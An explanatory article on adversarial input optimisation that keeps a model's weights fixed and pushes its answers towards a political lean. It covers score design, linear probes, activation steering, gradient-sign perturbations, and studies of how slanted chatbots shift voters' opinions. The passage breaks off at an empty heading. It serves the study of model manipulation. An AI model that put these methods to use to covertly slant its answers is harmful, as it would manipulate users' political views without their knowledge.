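# Optimising inputs to push a model further towards a preference or political lean

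## What it means to optimise an input and leave the model alone

A neural network computes its output from two collections of numbers. The first is its weights, which are set during training; a large language model has billions of them. The second is the input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a question. Most attempts to change a model's behaviour change its weights. Input optimisation keeps a trained model's weights fixed and changes the input in small steps to raise a chosen score of the model's output or internal state.

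The score can be almost anything the network computes smoothly, such as how strongly an image classifier's output points to "dog", how likely a chatbot is to give a particular reply, or how far its replies lean towards one party. Optimising the input to raise that last score can push a model further towards the party without retraining it.

### One backward pass, two gradients

Write S(x, θ) for the score, with x for the input and θ for the weights. The gradient of S with respect to x is a list of numbers, one for each entry of x, giving how fast S rises as that entry increases. Gradient ascent repeatedly moves a quantity a small step in the direction of its gradient. Training does much the same to the weights, except that it pushes an error L down instead of pushing a score up:

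θ ← θ − η ∂L/∂θ (training: the data stay fixed)

x ← x + η ∂S/∂x (input optimisation: the weights stay fixed)

Here η is the step size. A linear model with two weights shows the symmetry between updating the input and updating the weights. Let S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with weights (2, −1) and input (1, 1), so that S = 1. The gradient with respect to the input is the weights, and the gradient with respect to the weights is the input. A step of 0.1 on the input gives (1.2, 0.9) and a score of 1.5. A step of 0.1 on the weights gives (2.1, −0.9) and a score of 1.2. Both steps raise the score, but only the change to the weights carries over to every later input.

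Deep networks stack many such layers, and backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training them, works from the score back down through the stack. Suppose a layer multiplies its input a by a weight matrix W to give z = Wa, and the pass through the layers above has already produced δ = ∂S/∂z. The gradient for the layer's weights is then δaᵀ, and the gradient for a is Wᵀδ, which the layer below needs to do the same calculation. Training uses δaᵀ to update the weights. Input optimisation skips that product and computes only Wᵀδ at each layer, down to the bottom one, where a is the input itself. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes its method as the training procedure applied to the image, with the weights held at their trained values. It also explains that the largest entries of the input gradient mark the pixels that need to change least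 to affect the score most.

All of this requires the weights W at every layer. Access to a model's weights, and so to its gradients, is called white-box access. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has it, but a customer using a commercial chatbot does not.

### What goes in and what comes out

A picture is already a list of numbers, so it can be changed gradually, for example by making a pixel slightly brighter. Text is harder to change this way because a language model first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. The embeddings enter the first layer, so the gradient can be computed for them, but a slightly changed embedding usually doesn't correspond to any token.

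At the other end, the model produces one raw number, a logit, for every token that could come next (an image classifier produces one for every class). A function called the softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total. To get the probability of a whole answer y, multiply the probabilities of its tokens. It is easier to work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

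log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

An answer's log-likelihood rises smoothly as the model becomes more likely to give that answer, so it is a natural objective to maximise.

The optimisation also has to limit the size of the input, or of the change to it. Without a limit, S in the two-number example grows for ever as x keeps moving along w. A norm measures the size of a list of numbers. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squares, and the L∞ norm is the largest entry, ignoring signs.

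### Amplifying, installing and reversing

A lean is a tilt of a model's answers towards one political side, and a preference is a tendency to choose or favour one option over another. Both are systematic patterns measured across many questions, so a single partisan answer is not a lean. Neither term implies that the model holds convictions.

If a chatbot suggests a vegetarian dish six times in ten when people ask for dinner ideas, an input change that raises this to nine in ten amplifies a preference. If the chatbot picks each of two brands of tea half the time, a change that makes it pick one of them eight times in ten installs a preference. If it usually recommends the train over the plane, a change that makes it usually recommend the plane reverses a preference.

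Without a measurement on the unchanged input, researchers can't tell whether a shift amplified, weakened or reversed the model's lean. A one-point move to the left is amplification in a model that already leaned left, but a weakening or reversal in one that leaned right.

Training offers a clean illustration. Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, had language models of that year vote 100 times each in a simulated contest between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. They compared base models, which only continue text, with versions that had gone through instruction tuning, the later training that makes a text predictor into an assistant. The base version of Llama-3-70B voted for Biden 85 times and the tuned version 100 times. For Mixtral the figures were 47 and 100. The endpoint is identical, but on this test tuning amplified a lean in Llama and installed one in Mixtral. (Even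 the Llama case is less clear than it looks. All 15 of the base model's votes for Trump came when the prompt listed Trump first.)

Inputs can also shift a model's political lean without being optimised. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites an experiment by Törnberg and Schimmel in which stating a user's conservative identity in the prompt reduced but did not reverse models' liberal bias. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a similar effect in ordinary use. In the days before the 2026 US midterms, 160 people put the same election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts with the memory feature on and off, and two AI judges rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. That average combines two effects,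 because a shift towards the user's party strengthens an existing left lean for Democrats and weakens it for Republicans.

### From single units to DeepDream

Researchers first optimised inputs to look inside networks, not to steer them. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, wanted to know what a single unit deep in a network responds to. They fixed the weights and searched for the input of a given size that made the unit's activation h as large as possible:

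x* = arg max h(θ, x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

They started from random noise, then repeatedly took a step along the gradient and rescaled the result to the average norm of the dataset's images, until the unit's activation had nearly stopped rising. They called this activation maximisation. The networks were small and trained on handwritten digits and tiny patches of natural images. Different starting points could have led to different patterns, but most of the nine random starts they tried led to roughly the same one, and a pattern made for one unit mostly didn't activate the others. Restricting the digit images to valid pixel values, between 0 and 1, made the results worse, so they let the values run outside that range, which means the input that activates a unit most need not be a valid image.

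In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues optimised images for whole classes rather than hidden units, using a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Starting from a blank image I, they maximised S_c(I) − λ‖I‖₂², where S_c is the logit for class c and the second term penalises large pixel values. The resulting images showed several aspects of a class jumbled together. A softmax probability can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall, so they maximised the logit instead. They also tried maximising the probability, but the pictures were worse. Anyone who builds a score for a political lean also has to choose between logits and probabilities.

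The method reached the public in 2015 as DeepDream. In *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) began with targets such as "banana" and turned random noise into banana-like images. This worked only after they required neighbouring pixels to resemble each other, as they do in photographs. Images of dumbbells came out with muscular arms attached, apparently because the training photographs had rarely shown dumbbells without arms. They then dropped the target, fed in an ordinary photograph, picked a layer, and strengthened whatever that layer had already detected. One way to write this is to maximise ½‖h‖², where h is now the layer's whole list of activations. The gradient with respect to h is h itself, so units that already respond strongly get the strongest push and units with zero activation get none. A cloud that looks slightly like a bird comes out looking more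 like one, the layer detects the bird more strongly on the next pass, and after enough passes a detailed bird appears in the sky.

Turning noise into a picture of a banana is close to installing a new pattern, while making a faint bird shape in a cloud clearer amplifies one the network already detects. The result depends on the model as much as on the photograph. The network had trained mostly on pictures of animals, so animals appeared. Later work used the same method for other purposes, including adversarial examples (inputs slightly and deliberately changed to make a model err) and images that slant a chatbot's answers.

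### What slanted answers do to people

A small further tilt in a chatbot's answers matters because people's opinions tend to move with the answers. The following experiments measured how a slant affects people. In all of them, the slant came from training or from instructions in plain words, not from an optimised input.

Potter and colleagues ran their experiment in 2024, while Biden was still the presumptive Democratic nominee. Of 935 registered US voters, 695 had a five-exchange political conversation with Claude-3-Opus, Llama-3-70B or GPT-4-Turbo, and 240 wrote down their own thoughts instead. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone, but all three favoured Biden in conversation, whichever candidate the participant supported. Participants who talked to a model divided 100% between the candidates before and after the conversation, and Biden's share rose from 50.8% to 52.4%.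 Compared with the control group, the effect was between 1.5 and 2.3 points, depending on the model.

The study's most widely cited result, a voting margin that widened from 0.7% to 4.6%, needs careful interpretation. The calculation counts anyone who leans even slightly towards a candidate as a full vote, so a participant who moves from 50% to 51% support for Biden becomes a new Biden voter. It is also unclear whether the models' political lean caused the shift. Among neutral participants, more pro-Biden replies were associated with larger shifts, but GPT-4, the least slanted of the three models, had the largest effect relative to the control group.

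In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 299 Democrats and Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. All three chatbots were GPT-3.5-turbo, and they differed only in the hidden text added before every message. Participants drafted a city budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then revised it. Democrats who got the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who got the liberal version raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. These are large shifts for one short chat, though the budget was hypothetical.

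*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) separated a model's own lean from an assigned one. 616 people in Britain rated feminism from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their views without a model. Relative to the control group, the model moved opinions by −0.37 when it had no assigned stance, by −0.96 when told to hold that feminism has not gone far enough, and by +0.38 when told to hold the opposite.

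Frantzi and colleagues conclude that persuasion works best when the instruction agrees with the model's existing tendency. That is right when effects are measured from the control group. Measured from the uninstructed model, the instruction along the lean added 0.59 and the instruction against it added 0.75, a difference too small to rank them given standard errors of 0.12 to 0.16 on each estimate. The two instructions therefore had about the same effect, but half the effect of the instruction against the lean went to cancelling that lean. The study covers one topic and one model, since retired, and good arguments may simply be scarcer for one side.

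In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) told frontier models to argue for set positions on British policy in text conversations lasting a median of 14 minutes. Agreement rose by about 13.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted about something non-political. Elite debaters raised it by 8.3 points. The number of checkable claims a persuader made predicted the effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Because the models were told to persuade, the 13.9-point figure is closer to an upper limit than to the effect of an ordinary slanted answer.

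In everyday use the slant is much harder to spot. The judges in CITP Blog's audit found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the partisan differences seemed to lie in what the answers emphasised. It is still disputed whether noticing a slant protects people. In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, participants who recognised the bias were swayed no less than the others, but the researchers did not assign that awareness at random. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned a warning that the chatbot was biased against the participant's own party. The warning made the chatbot less persuasive overall, strongly on four topics and hardly at all on two, but someone who slants a chatbot by altering its input has no reason to include one.

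## How a known preference or political lean becomes a score to maximise

Researchers usually measure a chatbot's lean by rating its replies, as the CITP Blog audit did with two AI judges. Gradient ascent can't use such a rating, because the rating doesn't change smoothly with the input.

### Why a sampled reply gives no gradient

To write a reply, the software picks one token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The picking step blocks the gradient.

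Suppose the model answers a question about a tax cut with "support" at 60% and "oppose" at 40%, and the software always picks the more likely word. A slight change to the input moves the probabilities to 59% and 41%. The reply is still "support", so the rating stays the same and its gradient is zero. The rating jumps when "oppose" becomes more likely than "support". Picking words at random doesn't help, because the rating then varies from run to run even with the same input.

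The average rating over all possible replies does change smoothly. If r(y) is the rating of reply y, then

R(x) = Σ_y p(y | x) r(y)

∇R(x) = Σ_y p(y | x) r(y) ∇log p(y | x)

Nobody can sum over every possible reply, so using this formula means sampling many replies and averaging them, which is slow and noisy. In the second line, the input affects R only through the probabilities of the replies, so as a shortcut an optimiser can work on the log-likelihoods of a few replies chosen in advance.

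### Scores built from answers

Let q be a political question, y⁺ an answer with the wanted lean, and x the part of the input that the optimiser may change. The simplest lean score is the log-likelihood of the wanted answer, averaged over many questions:

S(x) = log p(y⁺ | x, q)

This score covers a whole answer, so it can reflect tone and emphasis as well as the position. But there are thousands of ways to argue for rent control, and the score counts only the one written down as y⁺. It can also rise for reasons unrelated to politics. If y⁺ is two blunt sentences, an input that makes the model blunter raises the likelihood of y⁺, and probably that of a blunt answer with the opposite opinion too.

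Subtracting the log-likelihood of an opposite answer y⁻ helps with this:

S(x) = log p(y⁺ | x, q) − log p(y⁻ | x, q)

Anything that raises both log-likelihoods equally now cancels out, which works best when the two answers match in length and style. The study that slants a Phi vision-language model with optimised images also sets wanted answers against unwanted ones, using a contrastive loss. But the difference between the log-likelihoods doesn't measure how often the model gives either answer. Suppose each answer starts at 40%, and a change to the input cuts the wanted one to 4% and the opposite one to 1%. The score rises from 0 to log 4, about 1.39, even though the model now says something else 95% of the time, possibly because it is refusing to answer.

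In a forced choice, the prompt labels two options "A" and "B" and asks for one letter. The softmax divides both probabilities by the same total, so the difference in log-likelihood reduces to a difference between two logits:

S(x) = log p(A) − log p(B) = z_A − z_B

Computing this margin takes one pass through the model. Among replies that are either A or B, the share of A is 1/(1 + e^(−S)), so a margin of 0 means 50%, 2 means 88% and 4 means 98%. The choice between share and margin matters for a model with a strong lean. At 98%, the share can rise by only two more percentage points but the margin can keep growing, so a large rise in the margin may change almost none of the model's answers.

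The margin also reflects biases that aren't political. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian attitudes in language models, warns that models tend to favour the option listed last, or to agree with a statement regardless of its content. The effect of name order in Potter and colleagues' simulated election may be a similar bias. Swapping the options exposes the effect of position. If the content contributes m to the margin and the position contributes c, one order gives m + c and the other m − c, so the average is m. *Political Plasticity* (2026) applies a related check to yes/no questions, measuring lean by the average probability of "Yes" and then reversing the meaning of the questions to see whether the result holds.

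A forced choice also rules out an answer that gives both sides. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) therefore uses multiple choice to get comparable numbers and open text to get closer to ordinary use. For preferences among many options, researchers can fit a utility, which assigns one number to each option, to a model's choices and build a score from those numbers.

### Scores built from activations

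An optimiser can also skip the answer and score the model's internal state:

S(x) = v · h(x)

Here h(x) is the list of activations at some layer, and v is a direction, a list of the same length that gives each activation's weight. A probe is a simple predictor, usually linear, that researchers train on activations to find such a direction.

The A/B margin is also a dot product with a direction, but the direction comes from the model's own weights. In the notation of Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, the probability of token t is proportional to exp(u_t · r), where r is the model's final activation vector and u_t is a fixed list of weights for that token. The margin is then (u_A − u_B) · r, so raising it always makes A more likely relative to B. With a probe, researchers choose the direction and the layer. They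 don't need to write down model answers, but later layers may not use that direction to produce text.

To train a political probe, researchers need examples with known positions. Kim and colleagues took theirs from DW-NOMINATE, a standard measure from political science. It uses a statistical model to assign members of the US Congress the positions that best account for their votes on bills, so nobody has to judge what the members say. Its first dimension runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

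Kim and colleagues prompted three open models, Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b, to write a statement by each of 552 politicians: the members of the 2019–2021 Congress and the president. They recorded the output of every attention head, a component that draws information from earlier tokens. Llama-2-7b has 1,024 of them. For each head they fitted weights θ that predict a politician's score yᵢ from the head's activations aᵢ, by minimising

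Σᵢ (yᵢ − θ · aᵢ)² + λ‖θ‖²

The second term keeps the weights small so that the probe doesn't fit noise. Each probe trained on half the politicians and predicted the other half.

Rankings of unseen politicians from the best single heads correlated with their true order at 0.846 to 0.861, depending on the model. Averaging the 32 best heads gave 0.864 to 0.885. With randomly shuffled scores the correlation was about 0.15, and more flexible, non-linear probes did no better overall. Because Congress is so polarised, a probe that detected only party and ranked members at random within each party would reach 0.75 if the parties were evenly split. The probes beat that, so they capture some of the order within parties, but much of the correlation could come from distinguishing Democrats from Republicans.

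The prompts contained little besides a name, so the probes might also have picked up memorised facts about famous people. To test this, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts naming 400 news outlets. The predictions correlated at 0.720 to 0.798 with Ad Fontes Media's ratings of the outlets' slant, which come from panels that each include a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning analyst. This is good evidence that the direction captures more than voting records, although a model can also memorise the reputations of well-known outlets.

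In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained probes on political language instead, using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and the newer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. At layer 18 of 32, the probe scored a randomly chosen Republican tweet higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one about 94% of the time. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4% of the time. The two percentages measure different things, but the activations evidently hold more partisan information than the model's direct answers show.

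A single left–right direction can still mix different political issues. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, built separate directions for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions in eight open models. In Llama3-8B, the correlation between the directions for economic equality (left) and civil authority (right) was 0.85 at layer 8 and −0.17 at layer 28. An optimiser that raised the equality score at layer 8 would probably raise the authority score too. Probes trained on one combined axis also did worse than the separate ones on questionnaire statements unlike their training data.

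### Testing whether a direction causes the lean

A probe finds whatever predicts the label, including things that merely accompany it. Activation steering tests for more than that. The experimenter leaves the input alone and adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs:

h ← h + αv

If the replies move left or right with α, the direction has some causal effect on them. The test needs a control, because any large push can disturb a model. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) has a good example, though it deals with correct answers rather than politics. Moving from the strongest negative push to the strongest positive one along a learned direction changed Qwen2-7B's results by 9.1 percentage points. Doing the same along a random direction, or one at right angles to the learned direction, changed them by less than one point.

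Kim and colleagues used their probe weights to steer models as they wrote 1,134 short essays on nine issues, from abortion to free speech. GPT-4o rated the essays' slant, after its ratings were found to closely match those of ten human raters. When Kim and colleagues steered 64 or more attention heads, the steering strength α correlated with the rated slant at 0.607 in Llama-2, 0.396 in Mistral and 0.381 in Vicuna. All three models already wrote on the liberal side of the scale without steering, so steering left amplified an existing lean, which steering right first had to cancel. Steering the later layers had almost no effect. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, also steered along directions fitted to DW-NOMINATE, and found that they carried over well to detecting political bias but less well to simulated voting.

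In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam pushed the model along the tweet-trained direction at layer 18 and collected completions of 150 sentence openings on contested issues. When pushed left, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with comprehensive coverage for every American. When pushed right, it completed the sentence with "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed the phrase to a real congressman, apparently without a source. Completions of some openings that weren't explicitly political also changed. Asked where to move in the US, the model suggested Austin and Portland under a left push and Oklahoma City and Omaha under a right push. Its advice on cars didn't shift politically.

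How Tam scaled these pushes affects what they show. The paper describes the push in two ways, as proportional to the activation's existing projection on the direction, and as 15–30% of the activation's total size. Write s = h · v for the existing partisan score, with v of length 1. The two rules then give

s → (1 + α)s (scaled to the lean already present)

s → s + α‖h‖ (scaled to the size of the activation)

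The first rule is amplification in the strict sense. With α at 0.3, a left score becomes more left, a right score becomes more right, and a zero stays at zero. With α at −0.3, the score shrinks but keeps its sign. This rule therefore can't create a lean in the score or reverse one, but the second rule can do both. Opposite answers to the same opening fit the second rule better. They are evidence that a push along this direction can reverse an answer, but only weak evidence about strengthening an existing lean.

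Tam gives examples but no success rate, and the results are mixed. Pushing the model either left or right produced arguments against repealing Obamacare. On adding seats to the Supreme Court, the left push produced an attack on the idea and the right push produced text that partly defended it, the reverse of the usual party positions. Removing the direction altogether, by subtracting (h · v)v, didn't reliably produce neutral text either. In one example, the model then continued "Medicare for All would" with "a step back for patient care".

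### When the score moves and the text doesn't

A follow-up, *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), compared the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, using 84 sentence openings and the same direction. The base model often took a side, while the Instruct model laid out several perspectives. Yet nearly all of the Instruct model's scores fell on the Republican side of zero. Its scores averaged 0.169, about twice the 0.080 average for tweets by Republican politicians.

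Format explains part of this. Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into thousands of narrower features, and found one feature that responds to numbered points, citations and formal phrasing. Of the 20 tweets Tam inspected for this feature, 18 were Republican. The feature adds about 0.03 to the score of a typical opening, so someone who maximised the Republican score might get longer lists. A constant that reflects the average congressional tweet adds another 0.114, so a score of zero doesn't mean neutral.

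Tam then pushed both models along individual features, including one for anti-Biden rhetoric and one for progressive advocacy. The partisan score changed by up to 1.46, nearly nine times the gap between the average scores of Democratic and Republican tweets. The change was the same in both models because it equals α times the overlap between two directions. The effect on the text differed, however. Under the anti-Biden push, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the Instruct model kept describing what the programmes are for.

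Tam's experiment shows that a probe score can rise enormously while the replies stay balanced. Tam concludes that alignment training, which includes instruction tuning, cut the link between partisan directions and text. That is too strong as a general claim, because pushing the same Instruct model along the whole direction did change its text in *The Amplifying Mirror*.

One problem is that a good probe discounts activations that vary a lot within each group, because they are noisy evidence. Suppose left and right texts differ on average by (1, 1) in two activations, whose variances within each group are 1 and 10. The standard linear discriminant divides each difference by its variance and gives the direction (1, 0.1). This direction separates the groups well, but a push along it changes the second activation only a tenth as much as the first, even though the average difference between the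 groups is the same in both.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between the discriminant and the plain average difference in three models. They held side effects on unrelated text constant, so that no direction could score better just by disturbing the model more. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was either the average difference itself or closer to it than the best direction for probing. The concepts were truthfulness and sentiment, so extending the result to politics is a guess. *The Amplifying Mirror* suggests the trade-off between steering and detection could be large there, because the plain average difference separated the parties' tweets much less well than the trained probe (71.5% against 94.5% on the same measure). As a compromise, *Capacity, Responsiveness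 and Alignment* (2026) restricts probes to directions with a large effect on later layers, which improved steering considerably and mostly preserved detection.

### Pushing activations and pushing inputs

Steering adds αv to the activations directly. Input optimisation can reach them only through the input. For a small input change δ, the activations move by about Jδ, where the matrix J records how fast each activation changes with each entry of the input. The gradient of v · h(x) with respect to the input is Jᵀv, so a step of size η along it moves the activations by

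Δh ≈ ηJJᵀv

The resulting change in activations usually points in a different direction from v. Let v = (1, 0), and let J have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 2). The input gradient is (1, 1), and a step along it moves the activations by η(2, 2). The score depends only on the first activation, which rises as intended, but the second rises just as much, so the later layers also receive an unintended change.

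A successful steering experiment therefore shows that a certain change in the activations would shift the lean, but not whether any permissible input produces that change. An optimised input could also shift the lean through changes that the probe's direction doesn't capture, since the input affects every layer, starting with the first.

The two methods also need different access to the model. Steering requires control of the model every time it runs, whereas input optimisation requires gradients only during the search for the input. The finished input then goes into the model like any other text or image.

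### Which lean is "known"?

All these scores assume that someone already knows which way the model leans. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested that assumption with Smartvote, a 75-question Swiss survey that matches voters to candidates. The models also had to vote yes or no on 48 real Swiss federal referenda.

On Smartvote, 66 models scored left of the parliamentary centre. Eight leading models also gave usable results on the referendum test. Barmettler ordered the six main parties from left to right and correlated that order with how often each of the eight models agreed with them. The average correlation was −0.77 on Smartvote, meaning the models tended to agree less with parties further to the right. On the referenda it was +0.34, and most models agreed more with the centrist Die Mitte than with any other party. All eight shifted in the same direction.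 Barmettler also reports that a model's Smartvote position didn't predict its referendum votes, but eight models are too few to detect anything but a very strong relationship.

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam suggests that the left lean in earlier studies may come from forced-choice questions, which don't let a model give both sides. That can't be the whole explanation, because the referenda were forced choices too. Barmettler favours the explanation that models become more cautious about change when a proposal is concrete, and that left-wing parties propose more change. Grok 4.20 voted yes on only three of the 48 proposals and rejected progressive and conservative ones at almost the same rate. A survey with mostly progressive proposals would have recorded this pattern as a right-wing lean.

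Smaller changes also affect the measured lean. Llama 4 Maverick voted yes on 65% of the proposals in German and 94% in Italian. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight open models in 14 languages and found that language, wording and answer format can all move a model's measured position. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that some of the measured lean is a response to the kind of person who seems to be asking. Two ways of reading the same questionnaire can also give different results. In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues steered Mistral-7B along directions for emotions while it answered Germany's Wahl-O-Mat voting guide. Positive emotions moved its answers on individual policies to the left and negative ones moved them to the right, but its ranking of the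 parties held steady under all 84 settings.

Models with a similar measured lean can also respond very differently to a push. In *Beyond the Surface*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) call the underlying property ideological depth, meaning how robust and complex a model's internal political representations are. They steered two models that initially gave mostly liberal answers. In Gemma-2-9b, the probability of a liberal answer ranged from nearly 100% down to 45%, depending on the layer and the direction of the push, so steering could roughly cancel the model's strong lean but did not reverse it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probability only ranged from 96% to 80%, and stronger conservative pushes mostly produced refusals.

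Kabir and colleagues attribute the refusals to a lack of political concepts inside Llama, because they found 7.3 times as many active features per statement in Gemma. The comparison is shaky because they tested the Instruct version of Llama but counted its features with a tool trained on the base model. Tam also used a probe to find plenty of partisan information in that same Instruct model. Training that favours caution seems at least as likely a cause of the refusals. Hu and colleagues saw something similar when they pushed Mistral-7B to the right on taxing the rich. The most likely next words turned negative in the middle layers, but in the last two layers the most likely word was one that leads into "this is a subjective question".

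Refusals are a particular problem for scores that compare two answers. If a conservative push turned most of Llama's liberal answers into refusals and only a few into conservative answers, it could still look like a large success when measured by the difference in log-likelihood between the two answers. Anyone who maximises such a score needs to count refusals and neutral replies separately.

The choice of test can change what kind of effect an experiment finds. Suppose an optimised input makes one of Barmettler's models agree more with the Swiss left on both the Smartvote and referendum tests. Measured from the Smartvote baseline, the input amplified an existing left lean, but measured from the referendum baseline, it moved a centrist model to the left, which is closer to installing a lean. If only the Smartvote answers moved, the result may show something about how the model answers surveys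 but little about how it handles real decisions.

A lean is reasonably well known if the unchanged model shows it on several instruments with different formats. The score should then average over wordings, answer orders and, where it matters, languages. For example, *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) used 11 paraphrases of every statement in 14 languages. At least one instrument should stay out of the optimisation, because the optimised score can keep rising after the lean has stopped increasing, which that score alone can't show.

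## The mathematics of adjusting an input step by step

To raise a lean score S(x), researchers look for the permitted change to the input that increases S the most. This change, written δ, is called a perturbation, and its largest permitted size, ε, is the perturbation budget. Nobody can solve this optimisation problem exactly for a large network, so the standard method solves a much simpler approximation that is accurate near the current input, moves the input slightly, and repeats.

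### The best small step

Close to x, a smooth score behaves almost like a linear one:

S(x + δ) ≈ S(x) + δ · ∇S(x)

Here ∇S(x) is the gradient with respect to the input. The approximation ignores curvature, but halving the size of δ cuts the resulting error to about a quarter. Since S(x) is fixed, the best δ is the one that maximises δ · ∇S(x), which depends on the norm used to limit the size of δ.

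An L2 budget limits the length of δ. The dot product equals ‖δ‖₂‖∇S‖₂ cos φ, where φ is the angle between the perturbation and the gradient. It is largest when the two point the same way and δ uses the whole budget:

δ = ε ∇S / ‖∇S‖₂, with a gain of ε‖∇S‖₂

An L∞ budget lets every entry move by up to ε, whatever the other entries do. There is no reason to hold any entry back, so each moves by the full ε in whichever direction helps:

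δ = ε sign(∇S), with a gain of ε‖∇S‖₁

The L1 norm ‖∇S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes this sign step once to increase a classifier's error.

For a small example, take the input (0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.4) and a linear score with weights w = (0.8, −0.5, 0.3, −0.2). The score is 0.29. If it is the margin between answers A and B in a forced choice, the model picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.29)) = 0.572. The gradient is w everywhere, and a budget of ε = 0.1 gives:

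| Budget | Perturbation | Gain | New score | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.615 |
| L2 | (0.079, −0.050, 0.030, −0.020) | 0.1 × 1.01 = 0.101 | 0.391 | 0.597 |

The L∞ step gains more only because it changes the input more. Moving four entries by 0.1 each gives an L2 length of 0.2, and an L2 step of that length would gain 0.202. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) compares the two budgets fairly by multiplying the L∞ budget by √d to get the L2 budget, where d is the number of entries.

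### Why many tiny changes add up

A rise from 57% to 62% is modest, but this input has only four entries. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528. Suppose the score is still linear and starts at 0.29, the average weight is only 0.001 in size, and ε is 8/255, which is eight of the brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The sign step then gains

8/255 × 150,528 × 0.001 ≈ 4.72

The score rises to 5.01 and the probability of A to 0.993. On average, each pixel value contributes about 0.00003.

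Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If a coin flip decides whether each value goes up or down by 8/255, the contributions mostly cancel. If every weight has magnitude 0.001, the score would typically move by about 0.012, and the sign step would move it 388 times as far. This factor is √d, so the advantage of following the gradient grows with the size of the input.

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the gain as εmn, for an input with n entries and weights of average size m, and concluded that it can grow in proportion to n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that m usually shrinks as n grows, by a factor of about √n, so the gain grows only with √n. Doubling the width and height of an image gives it four times as many pixels but only doubles the gain. They proved this for common image networks with random starting weights. In their experiments the growth persisted after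 training, although training that penalised large gradients weakened it. All of this work concerned classifiers' errors. The algebra applies to any smooth score, but the size of a particular lean score's gradient has to be measured.

### Why one step is not enough

For a linear score, a single step gives the exact answer. The gradient of a curved score changes as the input moves, so the best direction at the start may be a poor one a little further on. Take

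S = x₁ − (x₂ − x₁)²

starting from (0, 0), with an L∞ budget of 0.4. The gradient is (1 + 2(x₂ − x₁), −2(x₂ − x₁)), which is (1, 0) at the start. A single sign step of 0.4 therefore moves only x₁ and reaches (0.4, 0), where the score is 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.24.

Five sign steps of 0.1 do better:

| Step | Gradient before the step | Point reached | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.1, 0) | 0.09 |
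| 2 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.19 |
| 3 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.29 |
| 4 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.39 |
| 5 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.4), cut back to (0.4, 0.4) | 0.40 |

The score can't exceed x₁, and x₁ can't exceed 0.4, so 0.40 is the maximum in the box. At the start, the gradient's x₂ component is zero, because x₂ matters only once x₁ has changed. The improvement therefore comes from recomputing the gradient. Large steps also work in this easy case, and a second step of 0.4 would have reached (0.4, 0.4) too.

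Real networks can curve much more than this. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports successful image perturbations that had a negative dot product with the gradient at the original image. Under the linear approximation there, these perturbations would have lowered the score.

### The full procedure

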